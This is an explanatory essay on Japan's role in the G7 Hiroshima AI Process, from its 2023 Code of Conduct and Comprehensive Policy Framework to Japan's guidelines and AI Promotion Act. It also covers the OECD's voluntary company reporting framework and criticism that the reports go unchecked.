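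Japan may have added something to the labelling item. The September list mentioned watermarks and other ways to identify AI content, and by the end of October the heading also included "content authentication and provenance mechanisms". Yomiuri wrote that the draft apparently referred to Originator Profile, a Japanese technology for showing who published information online. Jun Murai, a Keio University professor, had described it on the Kyoto panel, and Kishida had recommended technology of that kind in his speech. The council had a similar idea of rating content by origin. However, the American commitments already included provenance, and the final G7 item is mainly about marking AI output, whereas Originator Profile identifies a publisher.

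The G7 went further than the White House on copyright and disinformation. The American commitments mention neither, although they cover ways to identify AI-generated content. The council had named copyright and disinformation as risks, but both were already on the leaders' agenda. The American commitments also omit the chain-reaction risk. That risk slightly resembles the council's concern about failures of widely used AI systems, though the council was considering how to respond, while the code covers testing for the danger beforehand.

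Several headings or explanations also refer to a system's "placement on the market", a phrase that resembles EU product law and doesn't appear in the White House commitments. The code has a broader scope than those commitments, which covered only generative models more powerful than any then released.

None of this rules out a role for the council. Japan's own proposal may have borrowed from the American commitments, which Takaichi mentioned to the council on 4 August. Officials may have known about them earlier, because Japan was one of 20 governments that the United States had consulted, according to a White House fact sheet reposted by News Photos Features. Council members could have recommended using the American text or suggested changes to it. If they did, they influenced what Japan chose to support, but that influence can't be identified from the wording of the code.

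### What the governments wanted

Antony Blinken and Gina Raimondo, the US secretaries of state and commerce, had said publicly that they would use the Hiroshima Process to "expand and internationalise" the companies' commitments (Blinken and Raimondo, *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly*). They saw the commitments as a way to limit near-term risks while encouraging innovation, and thought the United States had a responsibility to lead on governance because so many of the main AI companies were American.

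The EU had also supported the idea of a code. At the end of May, American and EU officials had promised to draft a voluntary AI code within weeks, according to the South China Morning Post's *US and EU officials developing guidelines for AI and other new tech*. They would probably present it to the G7 leaders in the autumn, and were considering watermarks and external audits, according to Law360's *US-EU Plan On AI Illustrates Differing Opinions On Regulation*. Japan was therefore chairing talks between partners who already planned a code of their own.

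By October the main dispute was about monitoring. The United States opposed any oversight of companies' progress, according to unnamed people quoted in *G-7 plans to ask AI companies to agree to watermarks, audits*, Bloomberg's report on the draft (Deutsch and Nardelli 2023). The EU wanted a mechanism to check compliance and publicly name companies that broke the code.

The sources didn't give reasons for the two positions, but each fits the government's wider policy. The Biden administration could do little to regulate AI without Congress, and it depended on companies' cooperation. The White House described the July commitments as a first step towards binding rules, so it wasn't against such rules in principle. The EU was finishing a law with binding duties, and the European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) presented the code as an international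 complement to that law. Checks on compliance would have brought the code and the law closer together.

Japan's public position was more general. Kishida wanted rules that countries outside the G7 could also use and that left room for Japan to develop its own AI. The Bloomberg report doesn't mention where Japan stood on monitoring. A council member had asked on 8 September who would monitor a code, and in Kyoto Ema asked the panel a similar question. Jun Murai answered that companies should assess themselves, with a third party also involved.

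The G7 members postponed the dispute in the final texts. They promised to develop proposals for monitoring tools, in consultation with the OECD, GPAI and others, and encouraged companies to set up ways of assessing themselves. The texts gave no one the power to name a company that broke the code. Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023) reported that the agreement came while Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, was visiting the United States to coordinate on AI, so some of the last bargaining may have taken place away from the Japanese chair.

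## The December 2023 framework and what became of it by 2026

The council met on 7 November 2023, eight days after the G7 leaders welcomed the principles and code for developers. The G7 still had to finish the principles for other AI actors, and Suzuki, the communications minister, asked the members for advice in a written statement. Their comments could still have affected the December texts.

### The council's doubts about the October texts

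One member complained that the G7's Guiding Principles did not mention disinformation, and suggested promoting technology to counter disinformation and the manipulation of public opinion, according to the minutes (AI戦略会議). The member was right about the principles, but officials had also given the members the G7's Code of Conduct, which does cover disinformation. Developers who follow the code commit to investing in tools that reduce risks, so it already contained part of what the member wanted.

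The Cabinet Office had proposed studying how to make companies follow Japan's own AI guidelines, possibly through third-party certification and external audits. A member welcomed this but doubted how much an audit could establish. Recent incidents at some companies with Japan's privacy certification mark had raised questions about whether the mark worked. Auditors might not be able to determine whether a system was fair, and their findings would go out of date as the system kept learning. The public might take a certificate as approval of the whole model, and a rigid checklist could add paperwork without improving safety.

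According to the September minutes of the AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議), the member who asked who would monitor a code also said that the people drafting the Council of Europe's AI treaty were discussing whether countries would need independent supervisory bodies. A voluntary code needs someone to check it, but a check on an AI system may prove less than people assume.

Members also raised scope in November. The Hiroshima AI Process and Britain's AI Safety Summit dealt with advanced, high-risk systems, while Japan's draft guidelines and discussions at the United Nations covered AI more broadly. One member wanted Japan's domestic and international positions to be consistent. Another pointed out that the line between developers, providers and users was blurring, since someone who connected several companies' tools and offered the result to others could become a provider without realising it.

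### The Comprehensive Policy Framework

The G7's digital ministers agreed on the Comprehensive Policy Framework at an online meeting on 1 December, and the leaders endorsed it on 6 December. According to the ministers' statement, G7 (2023), it has four parts:

- the OECD's 2023 report on generative AI
- the Guiding Principles, in one version for developers and another for all AI actors
- the Code of Conduct
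- joint projects, including an international competition to test ways of building trust and countering disinformation

The December framework added joint projects and principles for all AI actors. According to the communications ministry's slides, the G7 left the October principles unchanged and issued the second version alongside them.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* repeats the 11 headings from October without their explanations. Developers, providers and users should apply them "when and as relevant and appropriate". The G7 acknowledged that only developers can carry out some of the actions but didn't identify which ones, so a hospital that bought a chatbot, for example, would have to work out for itself which headings applied.

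Under the twelfth principle, which was written with users in mind, AI actors should look for ways to improve their own and others' digital literacy, including their understanding of how advanced AI can worsen the spread of disinformation. The G7 also encouraged them to share information about new risks and vulnerabilities.

The ministers added a work plan for 2024, when Italy would chair the G7. They would seek support from more governments, press more companies to commit to the code, and continue joint projects on disinformation and transparency. They also planned a website listing the organisations that had committed. They would work with the OECD and others to develop a proposal for monitoring tools.

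These texts only partly addressed the council members' points. The principles now mentioned disinformation, but treated it as something for people to learn about. The technology to counter it came under joint projects, which the ministers had already planned in September. On monitoring, the ministers largely repeated the promise in the October texts, without mentioning audits or certification. The principles still covered only advanced AI. They now also applied to providers and users, as the ministers had intended since September, but did not list separate duties for each group.

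### The meeting of 21 December

All eight members met Kishida for 25 minutes on 21 December, after the G7 had settled the framework. The minutes from Japan's Cabinet Office record that he thanked them for quickly sorting out difficult issues and giving the Hiroshima AI Process its "compass". He credited them with the direction of the process, not with any particular wording. Like Murai in November, he was giving a speech to thank advisers for their work.

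The members praised the result and then discussed how people would use it. One said that businesses might not know what "transparency" or "appropriate" use required of them, because the meaning varied by field. This member thought the flexibility was useful but said someone had to build up case studies. Others wanted the government to publicise its long draft guidelines for businesses and test whether they worked. A member again called disinformation a very important problem, because AI-generated images were now appearing around ordinary news stories as well as wars and politicians.

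Kishida said that the government would consider how to ensure compliance with the domestic guidelines, taking account of developments abroad. He also announced that Japan would set up an AI Safety Institute around January 2024 to study ways of evaluating AI systems and help write standards.

### Japan's guidelines and its AI law

The communications and industry ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business on 19 April 2024, after a month of public comment. The document merged three older sets of guidelines, from 2017, 2019 and 2022. The ministries' overview, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (総務省・経済産業省, 2024), names the council's Tentative Summary as the starting point, so the council's influence is easier to trace here than in the G7 texts. The ministries' own expert panels worked on the draft.

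The guidelines address scope in two layers. Ten general principles, such as safety, fairness and transparency, apply to businesses using any AI. Businesses involved with advanced AI should also follow the Hiroshima Guiding Principles, and those developing it should follow the Code of Conduct as well. Separate chapters cover developers, providers and business users, much as the Tentative Summary had recommended. An annex includes a checklist, which council members had asked for in September 2023.

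The guidelines carry no penalties. Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, argues that soft law may work in Japan because most businesses there accept it, but that guidelines often fail to reach smaller companies, and that malicious actors ignore them. In February 2024, a project team in the governing party proposed a law that would make developers of advanced AI notify and report to the government. Ichikawa thinks the team's main motive was to avoid criticism of Japan for having inadequate laws if advanced AI caused problems around the world.

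The council considered legislation on 2 August 2024, in a joint meeting with a new study group that Matsuo also chaired. According to the minutes (AI戦略会議, 2024), one participant had found that foreign companies lost interest in the guidelines when they heard there was no penalty. The participant wanted Japan to be able to compel disclosure and suggested certification or subsidies so that companies that made an effort would not lose out.

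Others worried that certificates might be valid only briefly because AI changes so fast, and that companies would face extra costs if each country set up a different certification scheme. One proposal was to require AI model developers to report on their risk management regularly and after serious incidents, while the government monitored them. Kishida listed compliance with international guidelines among the principles for any new system.

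The AI Promotion Act, which the Diet passed in 2025, was milder than that proposal. Ichikawa describes the bill as a "basic law" with no new regulations or penalties for businesses. It created an AI Strategic Headquarters, made up of all the ministers and led by the prime minister, and provided for a national AI plan. According to Shoji Watanabe's slides of September 2025, adapted from Cabinet Office material, the government can also analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and give businesses guidance and advice. Businesses must cooperate with government measures, and the government must prepare guidelines in line with international norms, which the slides link to the Hiroshima AI Process.

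Watanabe's slides still included the AI Strategy Council in their chart of Japan's AI policy. But by November 2025, the council's members had joined the new expert panel under the law, and that panel seems to have taken over the council's work. It is unclear whether the government formally dissolved the council.

### Support from other countries

Kishida announced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, for countries that support the process, at an OECD ministerial meeting in May 2024. Matsumoto told the joint meeting that the group had 53 countries and regions by that August. It had 55 in September 2025, according to Watanabe's slides, so nearly all the members had joined within the first three months.

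For Japan, the group of 55 supporting governments fulfilled part of the work plan and showed that support extended well beyond the G7. But the code is for organisations that develop AI, and support from governments does not show that any company has changed how it tests or releases a model.

### How companies report on the code

The monitoring proposal took longer. After G7 ministers issued a declaration at Trento in March 2024, the G7 called on the OECD to find ways to monitor voluntary use of the code, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). After a pilot, the OECD launched a reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies that committed to take part, seven of them Japanese. The others were Amazon, Anthropic, Google,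 Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce.

A company reports by filling in a questionnaire. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists the seven areas the first version covered: identifying risks, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research, and human and global interests. The company must answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report at least once a year. The OECD publishes the report in full.

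The OECD's staff check that the company is based in an eligible country, that no answers are missing and that the links work. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* explains that they do not assess whether the answers are true. They would therefore probably depend on outsiders to expose a false answer. Companies that commit to the code and complete a report can appear under a Hiroshima brand on the OECD's website. The OECD may remove them for missing a year, giving false information or acting inconsistently with their report, and it describes no other sanction.

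The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. On 28 May 2026, while France chaired the G7, the OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris. The new questionnaire is simpler for small companies and covers newer technology such as agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It also separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so each can focus on the questions relevant to its role (OECD (2026)).

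By the end of November 2026, the OECD's list had 60 reports from about 44 organisations, including 35 published since 2 October.

| Country | First round, 2025 | Second round, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| Italy and the United Kingdom | 0 | 0 |
| Other countries | 5 | 5 |

Most of the increase came from France, where the launch took place. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both rounds, but Meta, which signed the White House commitments in 2023, reported in neither. Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks pledged to use version 2.0 but had not published a new report by the end of November, more than a year after their last ones. France's Mistral AI made the same pledge but has never reported. The list also includes consultancies, the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory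 school, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how many leading developers are taking part.

### What the reports can show

The OECD's own study (OECD, 2025) examined reports from 20 organisations. According to its press text, reposted in EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways of evaluating and reducing risks, including adversarial testing and AI-based tools. The organisations wrote the reports themselves, so the study shows which practices they claim to have, not how well they carry them out.

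According to *Unmitigated?* (2026), a paper on how large companies respond to AI risks, Bogen and colleagues were less impressed, finding the first reports high-level, inconsistent in scope, and difficult to compare or verify. The paper argues that version 2.0 is an improvement but still lets an organisation describe its risk management process without disclosing which AI risks it faces or which safeguard addresses each one. It recommends reporting against a fixed set of controls and the risks each one addresses, so that readers could compare companies with each other and over time.

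A more basic criticism is that companies write the reports themselves and nobody checks them, so even a detailed, comparable report can't show whether a company complies with the code. The OECD acknowledges that a listing neither certifies compliance nor endorses a company's practices.

Supporters of the framework value the code as a common reference for countries with different laws. At a session in New Delhi in February 2026, which Japan's communications ministry co-hosted, participants discussed how voluntary reporting could complement national policies, help governments learn faster and bring their approaches closer together where safety and rights were most at stake (OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*). The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* likewise presents version 2.0 and the EU's AI rules as complementary. The G7 could agree on the code while the EU was completing a binding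 law and Japan was relying on guidelines, and Japan then built the code into those guidelines.

The reply is persuasive about why governments found the code useful, but it doesn't answer the criticism about compliance. The common reference is also of limited help with interoperability. The OECD warns participants that reporting "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". A company may be able to reuse some material from its Hiroshima report, but it must still satisfy the EU's requirements separately.
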